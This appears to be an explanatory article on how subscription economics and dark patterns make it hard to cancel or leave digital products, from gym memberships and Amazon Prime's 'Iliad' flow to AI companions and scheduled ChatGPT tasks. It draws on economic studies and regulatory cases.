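# How commercial pressure weakens users' ability to switch off or leave products, from subscriptions to AI companions and agents

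## What does it take to switch off or leave a digital product?

Many digital products are continuing services. The customer pays every month, the software runs largely on the company's computers, and the company keeps a record of what the customer does with it. Such a product has no single off switch, because it can keep charging money, doing work or storing data after the customer stops looking at it. An exit control is any means of pausing, stopping, turning off, opting out of, cancelling, deleting or leaving a product. Friction is the time, effort, confusion or discomfort a user faces between deciding to leave and leaving.

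The company that sells a digital product also designs the controls for leaving it, and has a financial interest in how well they work. A firm that charges by the month loses income when a customer cancels, and a firm that sells advertising loses income when people look away. The question is when a company's revenue depends on users staying, and whether that dependence changes the controls they get. Regulators have asked versions of this question about gyms and shopping sites for years. AI products complicate it because a user may now feel bad about leaving a chatbot, or may have set software to work unattended in her email.

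### One customer and three products

Ruth, an invented customer, pays monthly for OpenAI's AI assistant, ChatGPT, through a subscription she bought on her iPhone in Apple's App Store. She also pays monthly for a separate app, where she talks to a companion character most evenings. She has told ChatGPT to write her a briefing from her email and calendar every weekday morning. OpenAI's guide *Scheduled tasks* gives a similar example, in which the user connects Gmail and Google Calendar and has ChatGPT prepare notes for upcoming meetings.

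Ruth's evening app is an AI companion, a chatbot that its maker designs or markets for friendship, romance or emotional support. New York's legal definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes customer-service bots and systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is therefore harder to classify than the evening app, even if Ruth tells it just as much about her life.

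An AI agent produces the morning briefing. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts or a computer, under limited supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, uses a stricter definition. It includes only systems that can use tools at least three times without help and can change things on a computer as well as read them. A task that only summarised Ruth's mail would not meet the second requirement, but one that also drafted and sent replies might. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes agents more broadly, as systems that take an instruction in ordinary language, then plan and act towards the goal, potentially across several services. The broader definition fits Ruth's case and is the one that matters for exit, because even a read-only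 agent keeps running after she stops paying attention.

### Eight acts that people call "turning it off"

Suppose Ruth wants to switch off a digital product. She could mean eight different things by that, and each leaves something behind. The details for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's rules as of late 2026.

- She can end the session by closing the chat or the app. The conversation stops and nothing else does: the briefing arrives the next morning, both subscriptions renew, and the companies keep her chats. Removing ChatGPT from her phone would not change the bill either, according to OpenAI's *Canceling your ChatGPT subscription*. A companion app may even present the character as busy in the meantime. Replika is one of five popular companion apps that Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues worked through, screen by screen, for *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), and it shows users a "diary" of what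 the character supposedly did while they were away.

- She can silence notifications. In ChatGPT that setting is separate from the task, which goes on running. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* includes a warning that a completed task can use up part of a customer's allowance even when it posts no update. Silence can also take some finding. In Linky, a companion app that sent dozens of notifications a day, Rauh and colleagues counted at least four separate settings on two screens.

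- She can disable a feature, for instance by disconnecting Gmail from ChatGPT. That should cut the agent off from her mail, but the instruction to run every morning is a separate item with its own delete button. Features can also arrive uninvited. When a customer connects a bank account to ChatGPT, OpenAI may add a weekly finances update that the customer never asked for, and the customer then has to find it in order to pause or delete it.

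- She can pause the morning task. Future runs stop and the instructions stay where they are. So do the subscription and the old briefings.

- She can stop a task while it is running, if she catches it in time. A control that halts an agent's work, whether one action, one task or every task, is a stop control. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents, and no documented stop option for four. Stopping today's run does not recall a message that the agent has already sent, and it need not cancel tomorrow's run. Access can outlast the work as well. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the guide to a product that OpenAI has since retired, users learned that saved logins persisted from one session to the next until they cleared them.

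- She can cancel payment. Because she subscribed through Apple, she has to cancel through Apple, and at least 24 hours before the next billing date if she wants to avoid another charge. Cancelling ends the renewals. It brings no automatic refund, and the paid features normally last until the period runs out. The agent may last longer still, since OpenAI lets free accounts run a recurring task once a day. Her companion subscription is a separate job, and perhaps a slower one: Rauh and colleagues found it unclear how to unsubscribe in four of their five apps.

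- She can delete data, at several levels. Deleting the chat that holds her briefings pauses the morning task without deleting it. Deleting the task leaves the chat. If she once shared the task with a colleague, deleting the shared link leaves the colleague's copy in place. She can also delete the whole account, in which case, according to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, the company erases her data within 30 days, apart from a limited set that the law requires or permits it to keep. Apple goes on charging her.

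- She can leave and take her data with her. An export of her ChatGPT data would not include her scheduled tasks, so she would have to write out the morning instructions again for a rival service. The CMA, in *Agentic AI and consumers*, expects similar trouble with preferences and with an agent's "memory", the record of past dealings that makes it useful to one particular person. In the companion app she may also abandon a balance of in-app currency, virtual money that she bought with real money. What a user loses or must spend in order to leave one product for another, or for none, is the switching cost.

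No single step on this list accomplishes all the others. If Ruth deletes her ChatGPT account, Apple keeps charging her for a service she can no longer open. If she only cancels the subscription, the charges stop but years of her conversations stay on OpenAI's computers. To be rid of everything, she would have to save what she wants, delete any shared links and the morning task, cancel with Apple, close the ChatGPT account, and then go through the companion app in the same way. Missing a step leaves residual activity, which is anything a product keeps doing, charging or storing after the user has told it to stop.

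OpenAI publishes these rules, and on an iPhone its deletion screens warn customers who still have an active Apple subscription and offer a button for managing it. But the rules are in separate help articles, and customers won't think to look them up unless they already suspect that deleting an account might not end a subscription. People who advertise through ChatGPT risk more by not checking. OpenAI warns that deleting an account may leave ad campaigns running and adding charges after the advertiser can no longer log in to stop them.

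### Defaults, renewals and dark patterns

Most of what continues after Ruth's half-finished departure does so because she didn't stop it. A default is the setting or outcome that applies when the user does nothing, and subscriptions usually continue by default. With auto-renewal, this default is part of the contract, and the company keeps charging until the customer cancels. US law treats auto-renewal as one kind of "negative option". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection regulator, defines a negative option in its request for public comment, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), as any sales term that lets a seller treat a customer's silence as acceptance. A free trial that turns into a paid plan is also a negative option.

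Defaults are not harmful in themselves. The FTC accepts that negative options can bring substantial benefits to buyers and sellers, and few people would want to approve their phone contract every month. But silence is poor evidence of what someone wants. A billing system treats a customer who loves the service the same as one who has forgotten it, one who gave up halfway through cancelling or one who has died. OpenAI has instructions for stopping the recurring charges after a customer's death. Defaults can also help people leave. OpenAI may automatically pause a scheduled task when it is inactive, so part of Ruth's set-up could switch off through neglect, although her subscription would continue.

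When a design takes advantage of such habits, critics call it a dark pattern, meaning an interface that steers or limits users' choices in ways that benefit the company and harm the user. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines it for regulators in *Dark commercial patterns* (2022) as business practices that use the design of online choices to "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice". The report's examples include preselected options, repeated requests to change a setting, and making a service hard to cancel.

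Both definitions require a good deal of judgement. Rauh and colleagues had two researchers check each companion app independently. The pairs recorded 100 cases in which the app restricted or skewed the user's options, and disagreed about eight. Most of the disagreements were about when an ordinary way of keeping people interested, or of selling them something, becomes manipulative. Because any count of dark patterns depends on such judgements, a difference of a few between two apps means little, but the counts still help to show where users meet resistance.

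The term "dark pattern" also implies less about motive than it seems to. Rauh and colleagues use a definition that applies whatever the designer intended. The OECD notes that designers often bear no malice, and *Online choice architecture*, a CMA discussion paper, describes design as leading people towards certain decisions "deliberately or unintentionally". Calling Linky's notification settings a dark pattern therefore describes only their effect on the user. There are at least three possible reasons why the settings are like that.

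### Why an exit may be missing

A company may have deliberately made its product hard to leave. Behavioural economists call this "sludge", which the OECD explains as the deliberate addition of hassle that makes it harder for people to choose what is good for them. The interface alone rarely proves intent, because four settings on two screens could be deliberate or just poor design. Better evidence would be an internal message, or a test in which the company compared two cancellation routes and kept the one that fewer people completed.

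Neglect is probably also a common explanation. Someone has to build an exit control, test it and repair it when the product changes, and this work brings in no money. Neglect could well explain the gap in OpenAI's data exports. A scheduled task is a few lines of text and a time of day, which should not be hard to put in a file, but perhaps few customers have asked for it. Neglect may also explain why some business platforms in the index by Staufer and colleagues let users stop one agent only by stopping them all. Commercial pressure still contributes, because a company has much more reason to quickly fix a broken payment page than a broken cancellation page. Its exits can therefore deteriorate without anyone intending it.

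Some exits are missing or slow for a good reason. Deleting an OpenAI account does not end a subscription bought through Apple's store, because Apple runs that subscription. A customer who has lost access to her account must give OpenAI an email address and two billing details before it will cancel for her. These checks slow her down, but without them a stranger could cancel her plan. Safety can also justify incomplete deletion. According to *How long do you store my data?* by Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, it normally removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days. If its automated checks flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, however, Anthropic keeps the chat for up to two years and the related safety scores for up to seven. Otherwise someone who had used Claude to prepare a crime could erase the evidence by deleting the chat.

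A good reason to delay deleting data doesn't determine how long the delay should be. OpenAI gives itself 30 days to erase an ordinary deleted chat, but it gave itself 90 for the chats and screenshots of its retired agent. The screenshots may have been harder to erase, or perhaps nobody had pressed for a shorter limit. A company can have a real reason for not offering a control and also be glad not to offer it, and outsiders will often see only that the control is missing.

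One way to separate the causes of a missing control is to ask whether it would still be missing if the company earned nothing from users staying. Anthropic would presumably still want to keep flagged chats. But no company would then bother to make cancelling deliberately difficult, and neglect would make signing up as difficult as cancelling. The test requires knowing how much the company gains when users stay, which varies greatly with how it charges.

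## Why can it pay a company to make leaving hard?

A subscription business can fairly easily estimate how much it gains by keeping a customer. Customer lifetime value is the total profit a company expects from a customer before she leaves. If customers leave at a steady rate, it is roughly the monthly margin (the fee minus the cost of serving her) divided by monthly churn, the share of customers who leave each month. A service that loses 5% of its customers every month keeps the average customer for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months, so at a margin of $20 a month she is worth $400. If churn falls to 4%, she stays for 25 months and is worth $500.

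The company in this example made each new customer worth 25% more by keeping one extra person in every hundred each month. The gain is the same whether it improved the product or hid the cancel button. In one respect hiding the button is better business, because a customer who has lost interest but still pays costs very little to serve. Losing customers is also expensive because, as Nguyen (2025) notes in *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer*, winning a new customer often costs more than keeping an existing one.

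The formula leaves out how many people sign up, and that number could fall if a company gets a reputation for being hard to leave. Whether making it hard to leave pays therefore depends on how much longer customers stay and how many people it deters from joining.

### Paying for a gym and not going

Much of the theory about profiting from customers who fail to leave goes back to research on gyms. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier examined three years of records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Two of the clubs offered a ten-visit pass for $100, a monthly membership for $70 to $85 that renewed until the member cancelled, and an annual membership that cost ten times the monthly fee and lapsed at the end of the year. Members who paid at least $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit. Four in five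 would have spent less by paying per visit.

Members were also slow to cancel, even though they only had to send a note or tell the club in person. On average, monthly members canceled 2.31 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187, and a fifth of members took at least four months.

DellaVigna and Malmendier worked out how long a rational member would wait to cancel. Suppose cancelling takes an hour, which she values at $10, and each day of delay costs her $2.33 (a $70 fee spread over 30 days). She might wait for a day when cancelling is less trouble. But waiting can save her at most $10, so she shouldn't expect to wait more than about 4.3 days (10 ÷ 2.33), whereas real members took more than two months.

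"Paying Not to Go to the Gym" favors overconfidence as the explanation for members' choices. In a separate survey, 48 people expected to make 9.5 gym visits a month, while members in the club records averaged 4.17. Members also seem to have misjudged how likely they were to cancel. Those on monthly contracts paid extra for the option to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after a year. Monthly contracts renewed automatically, while annual contracts ended unless the member renewed them. By the 27th month, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and forgetfulness or pushy sales staff could explain part of the pattern.

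Inertia is the tendency to keep a product one wouldn't choose again, through inattention or because acting takes effort. Economists call a customer "naive" if she doesn't foresee her own inertia and "sophisticated" if she does. A naive customer who expects to cancel after a month will ignore the price of later months, so the company can make the first month cheap and recover the money afterwards. DellaVigna and Malmendier made this argument in a 2004 theoretical paper, showing how firms can exploit overconfidence with automatic renewal and prices that rise later.

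### What happens when a bank card expires

A long subscription may just mean that the customer likes the product, so to measure inertia, researchers need a moment when existing subscribers have to choose again. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses the replacement of payment cards. When a card expires or its owner loses it, the subscriber typically has to enter the new details. Subscriptions normally renew if the subscriber does nothing, but once the old card stops working, doing nothing means cancelling. A card's expiry date has no obvious connection with how much its owner enjoys a streaming service, so replacement works as a natural experiment, which researchers can use much as they would a deliberate trial.

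The records came from a large US payment network and covered ten subscription services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. The network's terms forbid naming them. The final sample had about 635,000 subscriptions, with card replacements 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, compared with 8% a month for two months around a card replacement. A chart in *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* (2023), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the paper, shows the share of people still subscribing dropping from about 75% to about 52%.

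Most of those subscribers seem to have cancelled rather than moved the payment to another card, since they used the replacement card for groceries and petrol almost exactly as often as they had used the old one. A study by Denmark's competition authority, which Einav and colleagues cite, similarly found that subscribers were 70% more likely to cancel if a payment had failed.

The harder problem is why these people hadn't cancelled earlier. Einav and colleagues built two models, one for each plausible reason.

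In the inattention model, a subscriber's liking for the service drifts from month to month. She cancels once it is worth less to her than the price, but only if she is attentive that month. The probability that she is attentive is λ (lambda) in an ordinary month and 1 in a month when her card is replaced. For each service, the researchers estimated λ, how stable people's tastes were and how keen they were when they joined by finding the values that best reproduced the actual retention curve. On average λ was 0.18, and it ranged from 0.04 to 0.50. Even at the service with the most attentive customers, people made a real decision only about once every two months.

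In the switching-cost model, the subscriber is always attentive but incurs a cost if she cancels in an ordinary month or renews in a replacement month. At the median service, the estimated cost was 0.8 times an average new subscriber's monthly benefit net of price, and at three services it was at least three times that benefit. Einav and colleagues call some of these estimates "implausibly big" and suspect that inattention matters more, though they cannot settle this with their data.

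For each service, they then simulated ten years of payments by 100,000 subscribers, with and without inertia. Inertia raised revenue by 87% on average in the inattention model and by 120% in the switching-cost model. The gain varied widely between services. In the inattention model, it was 14% at service G, where inertia lengthened the average subscription from 20.4 months to 23.8, and 230% at service B, where the average subscription went from 3.9 months to 14.2.

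### What inattention costs one subscriber

Suppose Ruth loses interest in a $20-a-month service, and before each monthly charge there is an 18% chance that she notices and cancels. The probability that she makes the first unwanted payment is 0.82, the second 0.82², and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.82 ÷ 0.18, so on average she makes about 4.6 unwanted payments, which cost her $91. At the service where the monthly chance of cancelling is lowest, 4.5%, she would make about 21 unwanted payments and spend more than $420. At the service where it is highest, she would make about one.

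Suppose the company has to ask her every six months whether she wants to continue, and the subscription ends if she doesn't answer. In the worst case, she loses interest just after answering and can make up to five unwanted payments before the next decision. The expected number is 0.82 + 0.82² + … + 0.82⁵, or about 2.9, at a cost of $57. If she loses interest at a random point in the six months, the average is about 1.6 payments.

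An active choice is a point at which a service continues only if the user says so. Einav and colleagues simulated active choices at different intervals for all ten services, with these average results.

| How often subscribers must choose | Extra revenue from inertia (inattention model) | Extra revenue from inertia (switching-cost model) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 87% | 120% |
| Every 24 months | 80% | 110% |
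| Every 12 months | 67% | 92% |
| Every 6 months | 49% | 63% |
| Every 3 months | 28% | 30% |
| Every month | 0% | 0% |

A choice every six months removes an estimated 45% of the excess in the first model and 48% in the second. A yearly choice removes less than a quarter in either model, since most of the unwanted payments have gone through by then. A monthly choice removes all of the excess, but it would also annoy satisfied customers every month.

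The simulation holds prices fixed, but a company that lost this income might well charge more. Murooka and Schwarz (2016), who modelled markets with automatic renewal, found more reliable benefits from making it easier to switch when a company raises its price. Einav and colleagues also assume that anyone who cancels never returns, but about a fifth of the people in their data who cancelled came back within the 25 months they tracked. Another simplification may make their estimates too low. Some companies can update card details automatically, so their customers don't have to make a decision when a card is replaced. If only three-quarters of subscribers had to pay attention when their cards changed, the average gain from inertia in the first model would rise from 87% to 108%.

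The extra revenue isn't spread evenly across customers. Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4% of customers who had ever used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that economists treat as a rough sign of low financial sophistication. In the inattention model, inertia more than tripled revenue from this group and almost doubled revenue from everyone else.

### Readers who saw it coming

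Card records only cover people who have already signed up. The best evidence on people who haven't is a field experiment in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026). Between May and August 2018, a large European newspaper showed randomly chosen trial offers to about 1.4 million readers who had hit its paywall. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials also varied in length (two weeks or four) and price (free or €0.99). After any of the trials, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months, then €34.99 a month. Readers had to cancel by phone, letter, email or the newspaper's contact page.

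Readers who saw an auto-renewing offer were 35% less likely to take up any subscription during the trial period. The researchers roughly estimate that adding €4 to the price of the trial would have had about the same effect. Over the trial and the following 20 months, the newspaper had 23% fewer subscribers among those readers. Fewer than one reader in 200 ever subscribed, but with 1.4 million readers there were still several thousand subscribers to compare.

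The readers who did accept auto-renewal behaved much like the subscribers in the card data. In any given month, someone who wanted to leave had an 85% chance of failing to cancel. Many weren't reading the paper either. Among people still subscribing after a two-week auto-renewing trial, about half didn't open the website in the next fortnight. Of those who had actively chosen to renew, 91% did. (Those two groups were small, at 85 and 75 readers.)

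Miller and colleagues then estimated how many readers foresaw their own inertia. A reader who would accept a trial that ends by itself but refuse one that renews is probably worried about forgetting to cancel, while a reader who accepts either and then gets stuck probably wasn't worried. On this reasoning, about 46% of readers were inert, and only 8% of the inert readers were naive. The naive share rises to 17% if the researchers count trial-takers differently, but a large majority of inert readers still saw the problem coming. Nobody asked the readers what they expected, so the result depends on the model. Some readers may have disliked the auto-renewing offer enough to avoid the newspaper afterwards. The researchers call this "spite", and in their model it is worth less than three cents a month.

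### Why the two studies disagree about profit

The two studies find nearly the same strength of inertia. An average λ of 0.18 means an 82% chance of not acting in a given month, and the newspaper's figure was 85%. Einav and colleagues treat the set of subscribers as fixed and estimate how much longer they pay, while Miller and colleagues also count the people who looked at the terms and decided not to subscribe.

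Studying only subscribers can also overstate how naive the public is. People who are aware of their inertia tend to avoid auto-renewing trials, and people without inertia cancel on time, so naive people are overrepresented among paying customers. In the newspaper model, they were about 4% of readers but up to 20% of subscribers in the first months at full price.

By a rough calculation, if auto-renewal drives away 35% of customers, a company must earn at least 54% more from each remaining customer to break even (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). In the inattention model, six of the ten services studied by Einav and colleagues reach that threshold. But 35% is probably too high, because many of the readers who stayed away wanted a cheap trial and would never have paid full price. After the trials ended, auto-renewal had reduced the newspaper's subscribers by only 7%. At that rate, a company needs about 8%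 more from each remaining customer, which all ten services easily exceed. The calculation assumes that people react to a home-security contract as they do to a newspaper trial, which may be wrong. Still, it suggests that customers' awareness reduces the profit from inertia but usually doesn't eliminate it.

The newspaper's revenue fits that interpretation. Auto-renewal brought in clearly more money in the first months after the trial. By the 16th month the difference could have been due to chance, though the researchers' best estimate still favoured auto-renewal by about 2.5 cents per reader, compared with the roughly 28 cents per reader that the auto-cancelling offers earned. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about an earlier version of the study, Sahni says that auto-cancellation is eventually "the strategy that pays off". The 2026 figures support that if the newspaper wants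 more readers, who also see its advertisements, but not if it wants more subscription revenue.

How widely a newspaper would use auto-renewing offers depends heavily on its goal. Miller and colleagues used each reader's browsing history to predict which offer would work better on that person. A newspaper that wanted the most revenue would give auto-renewing offers to 79% of readers, while one that wanted the most subscribers would give them to 11%.

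The experiment varied only whether a trial rolled over into a paid plan. The newspaper's ordinary subscriptions renewed automatically whichever trial a reader had seen, and cancelling was equally awkward for everyone. The experiment therefore can't show whether the newspaper would have gained or lost by making cancellation easier.

### When does competition protect customers?

Customers' awareness is the best protection, because people who know a company's terms are bad are less likely to sign up. Nguyen's model shows how this might limit the length of free trials. Every customer in the model knows that she may forget to cancel. A longer trial earns the company more from forgetting, since a deadline three months away is easier to miss than one tomorrow, but it also deters more people from signing up. The company chooses a length that balances the two effects. If cancelling becomes easier,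 it shortens the trial. The model is theoretical and uses no data, but it suggests that a company can profit from forgetting even when every customer knows the risk.

Economists have traditionally hoped that competition would protect naive customers. Companies that expect to earn a lot from people who never leave should compete for them with generous sign-up deals, which would return the later profits to customers. *Procrastination and Competition Failure*, a 2026 paper by Andre, Heidhues and colleagues, models how this can fail. Suppose one service offers a free first month and then charges $20 a month, while an identical rival charges $12 a month from the start. A customer who is sure she will switch after a month picks the first, because that month is free. If she then puts off switching and stays for ten months, she pays $180 instead of $120. The rival's lower price didn't win her business,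 so the rival has little reason to keep it. The paper finds that such procrastination can keep prices high even when the products are perfect substitutes, and that sign-up deals often make the problem worse. Consumers surveyed for the paper gave answers that fitted the model's logic.

Awareness is also of limited use to customers who have no decent alternative. The newspaper's readers could avoid every trial by buying a one-day pass for €2, which was the most common purchase. If a company has hardly any rivals, or they all renew automatically, an aware customer can only accept the terms or go without. The company therefore loses fewer sign-ups when it makes its terms worse.

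Managers can also misread their own results. For several months after the newspaper's trials ended, readers who had seen auto-renewing offers spent 20% to 38% more days as subscribers. This advantage disappeared only after about a year. A manager with a quarterly target would have stopped the test earlier and concluded that auto-renewal worked better. Counting only the people who took a trial would have made it look better still, because that leaves out everyone who refused the offer. Among those who took a trial, the share who went on to pay for at least a month was 1,200% higher with auto-renewal.

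All of this protection depends on customers being able to see the terms before they sign. The newspaper's terms were clear enough for this. When the researchers showed the offers to 101 people in its home market, 98 correctly said whether the trial would renew. Customers are less likely to be put off by unpleasant terms that are hard to see in advance. Nguyen cites the standard example from economic theory, a printer whose buyers don't think about the price of ink. A cancellation process is harder to inspect than the price of ink, because most people first see it when they try to leave. A company that adds three screens to the process can collect the extra months of payment straight away, and hardly anyone signing up that day will know about the screens.

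## How do companies obstruct cancellation, and how much does it change what people do?

To learn what cancelling involves, Sheil, Acar and colleagues (2023) took out 67 news subscriptions and then cancelled them all. Their paper, *Staying at the Roach Motel*, takes its title from Harry Brignull's name for a service that is easy to join and hard to quit. The researchers invented five customers, in Germany, the Netherlands, England, Texas and California, and gave each one a virtual payment card and an internet connection that appeared to come from the customer's location. In January and February 2023, they used these identities to subscribe to 34 news sites, with the European customers also joining American sites, and recorded the screen as they cancelled.

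The news audit covered only 34 sites, and large newspapers may treat customers better or worse than gyms or software companies do. In a broader check in 2024, consumer authorities reviewed 642 subscription sites and apps and found at least one possible dark pattern on about three-quarters of them. But they counted dark patterns of every kind, many of them at sign-up, so the news audit is better evidence on cancellation.

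### From the account page to the last charge

Customers who want to cancel first have to find out how. All the European news sites and eight of the nine American ones explained this somewhere, though sometimes only in their help pages. Other industries may be worse. German law has required subscription websites to have a cancellation button since July 2022. Later that year, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations examined about 840 sites in various industries. Sheil and colleagues report that 349 had no button, 65 hid it and 38 gave it an invalid label, so more than half did not comply. The law was only months old, and some of those companies may not have got round to adding a proper button.

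Customers who subscribe online sometimes can't cancel online, as was the case for four of the 67 subscriptions. The Wall Street Journal let the Californian customer cancel online in five clicks but made the Texan customer phone. California requires companies that sell subscriptions online to let people cancel online, and Texas had no such law.

Cancelling by phone is much harder for some people than for others. In a 2017 survey that Sheil and colleagues cite, people with mental health problems were three times more likely to avoid cancelling if they had to do it by phone. Some of those surveyed worried that the company would pressure them to stay. Customers with impaired hearing may be unable to cancel by phone at all.

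Companies usually obstruct online cancellation with a series of extra screens. This table shows averages for customers using sites in their own country. The click counts exclude subscriptions that customers had to cancel by phone.

| Customer's location | Clicks to subscribe | Clicks to cancel | Sites that made an offer to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.1 | 5.1 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 3.0 | 4.9 | 56% |
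| England | 3.3 | 5.4 | 50% |
| Texas | 3.5 | 6.0 | 78% |
| California | 3.5 | 5.7 | 78% |

The average gap is between one and two and a half clicks, which is smaller than complaints about cancelling might suggest. Some sites were much worse, such as Bloomberg, which sent its American customers through a chatbot and took ten clicks. The count also leaves out the clicks needed to answer survey questions. Nearly every American site asked why the customer was leaving, and about four in five of those surveys were compulsory. Some sites made customers type out a phrase before they could cancel.

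Besides delaying users, companies can word buttons to make them uncomfortable about cancelling. Designers use the term "confirmshaming" for wording that makes users feel foolish or guilty for saying no. Amazon used a mild form at checkout, warning shoppers in the link for declining Prime membership that they would not receive "free shipping". On a cancellation page, the same technique means the customer has to click a button worded as a statement that she is giving up her benefits.

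The company may then offer a discount or a pause. A pause can be useful to someone who is going away for a month, but if the subscription restarts automatically, a customer who forgets about it will be charged again. Three of the news sites instead had a switch that turned off automatic renewal, so a customer who used it and then forgot about the subscription paid nothing more.

Customers may reach the last screen and still not know whether they have cancelled. About one in ten news sites sent no confirmation email, which leaves customers with little to show their bank if the charges continue. The sites all kept customers' email addresses and went on sending news and invitations to come back. Customers who wrongly believe they have cancelled are worse off, and the FTC accused Amazon of causing this, among other things.

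### Amazon Prime's "Iliad"

Prime is Amazon's paid membership, which includes faster delivery and streaming video. When the FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, Prime cost Americans $14.99 a month or $139 a year. Membership fees brought in $25 billion a year, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023). Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", apparently after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

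A shopper could join Amazon Prime in one or two clicks while paying for something else. She could also join on other devices, including Amazon's Fire TV. GALA's *A Prime Example of Dark Patterns* explains that to leave, she had to contact customer service or go through Iliad, the online cancellation process. The FTC describes that process as follows.

1. She searched through several drop-down menus and columns of options for a button labelled "End Membership".
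2. She clicked it, and her membership did not end. The button took her to the first page of Iliad.
3. She passed through pages that advertised Prime's benefits and invited her to change her payment plan or accept another offer to stay, as *FTC Slams Amazon with Lawsuit Over Prime Subscriptions* describes.
4. She was out only when she had finished what the FTC called a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option" process.

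The second step probably did more harm than the number of clicks suggests. Someone who pressed "End Membership" and closed the page had good reason to think she had cancelled, and would have learned from her next card statement that she was still being charged. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* notes that the FTC needed 11 pages to describe everything a customer might encounter while cancelling.

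The FTC had also seen internal Amazon documents. Its *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that the main purpose of Amazon's cancellation process was to "thwart" people who wanted to cancel, and that senior executives slowed or rejected simpler designs because those designs would have reduced profits. Amazon told Vice that the FTC's claims were "false on the facts". Much of the original complaint is blacked out in the public version, so readers cannot check all of the evidence.

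In July 2022, after complaints from consumer groups, Amazon gave European customers a clear cancel button and let them cancel their membership in two clicks. Americans had to wait until April 2023. For about nine months, Amazon kept a longer cancellation process in the US for much the same membership, and it is hard to think of a technical reason for the difference.

Amazon shortened the American cancellation process for Prime shortly before the FTC sued. The FTC was still not satisfied, and counted five clicks on a computer and six on a phone, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Used Dark Patterns To Dupe Prime Subscribers*. Click counts depend on where the counting starts, which may be why these are so much higher than the two clicks reported for Europe.

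The case ended in a large settlement, with no ruling on Iliad. The US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to provide "simple" ways to stop recurring charges. On 17 September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken a different part of the act by collecting customers' billing details before telling them all the terms. He left a jury to decide whether cancelling was simple, because there was "competing evidence" (Subscription Insider, *Amazon Prime Faces Trial After Judge Rules Subscription Practices Violated Federal Law*). Amazon planned to argue that it offered "multiple simple methods" (Swift, 2025, *High-stakes Amazon trial against US FTC could set precedent for subscriptions*).

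Amazon settled before the jury reached a verdict, agreeing on 25 September, the second day of the trial, to pay $2.5 billion. This consisted of a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Amazon admitted no guilt, but the settlement requires it to follow rules for its sign-up and cancellation pages for ten years. The total was about a tenth of one year's Prime fees and covered claims about sign-up as well as cancellation.

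The refunds are partly for people who tried and failed to cancel online between June 2019 and June 2025. To qualify, they must also have used no more than 20 Prime benefits in any 12-month period after joining, according to the FTC's refund page. The limit is presumably meant to identify customers who didn't want the membership, but it is a rough test, since someone who failed to cancel might well keep ordering parcels while she was still paying for Prime.

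### How many people give up?

The most direct public figure on the effect of obstruction comes from internal Amazon documents leaked to Insider in 2022. They showed that Prime cancellations fell by 14% after the company introduced Iliad, Vice reports. If Iliad caused the whole fall, it stopped about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have left.

That "if" matters because the figure compares cancellations before and after a change, with no group of customers who kept the old process, and Prime may have become more attractive for other reasons. A fall in cancellations also does not show how many people gave up for good and how many came back the next month and cancelled.

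Still, an effect of 14% is plausible, and a failed attempt to cancel can be expensive. If a Prime member gives up halfway through Iliad and becomes as inattentive as the average subscriber in the card data, she will make about 4.6 more payments before she leaves, totalling $68. The extra screens take only a few minutes, but if they lead her to put off cancelling, she may then forget and keep paying.

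Experiments would give a firmer answer, but the best-known one tests sign-up more than cancellation. In a study published in 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz led Americans taking an online survey to believe they had signed up for a data-protection plan with a monthly fee, then let them opt out. When participants could simply accept or decline, about 11% kept the plan. Mild dark patterns, such as marking acceptance as "recommended" and adding a step for people who declined, raised that to about 26%. A more aggressive version with further screens and enforced waiting raised it to about 42%.

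Those effects are far larger than Amazon's 14%, most likely because the people in the experiment had only just heard of the plan and probably had no firm view of it. A customer who looks for a cancel button has already decided to cancel, so she should be harder to dissuade. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few screens can change a weak preference, but much weaker evidence that they can change a strong one.

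No published trial has let some subscribers cancel in two clicks, required six of others, and followed both groups for a year. Any large subscription company could run one, and some probably have, but they have little reason to publish the results.

Obstructing cancellation affects some people more than others. Sheil and colleagues mention a study by Glaser of four large streaming services, which found dark patterns in the cancellation process of every service except Netflix. When participants tried to unsubscribe, those in their fifties had more trouble than younger ones.

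### Microsoft's cheaper plan behind the cancel button

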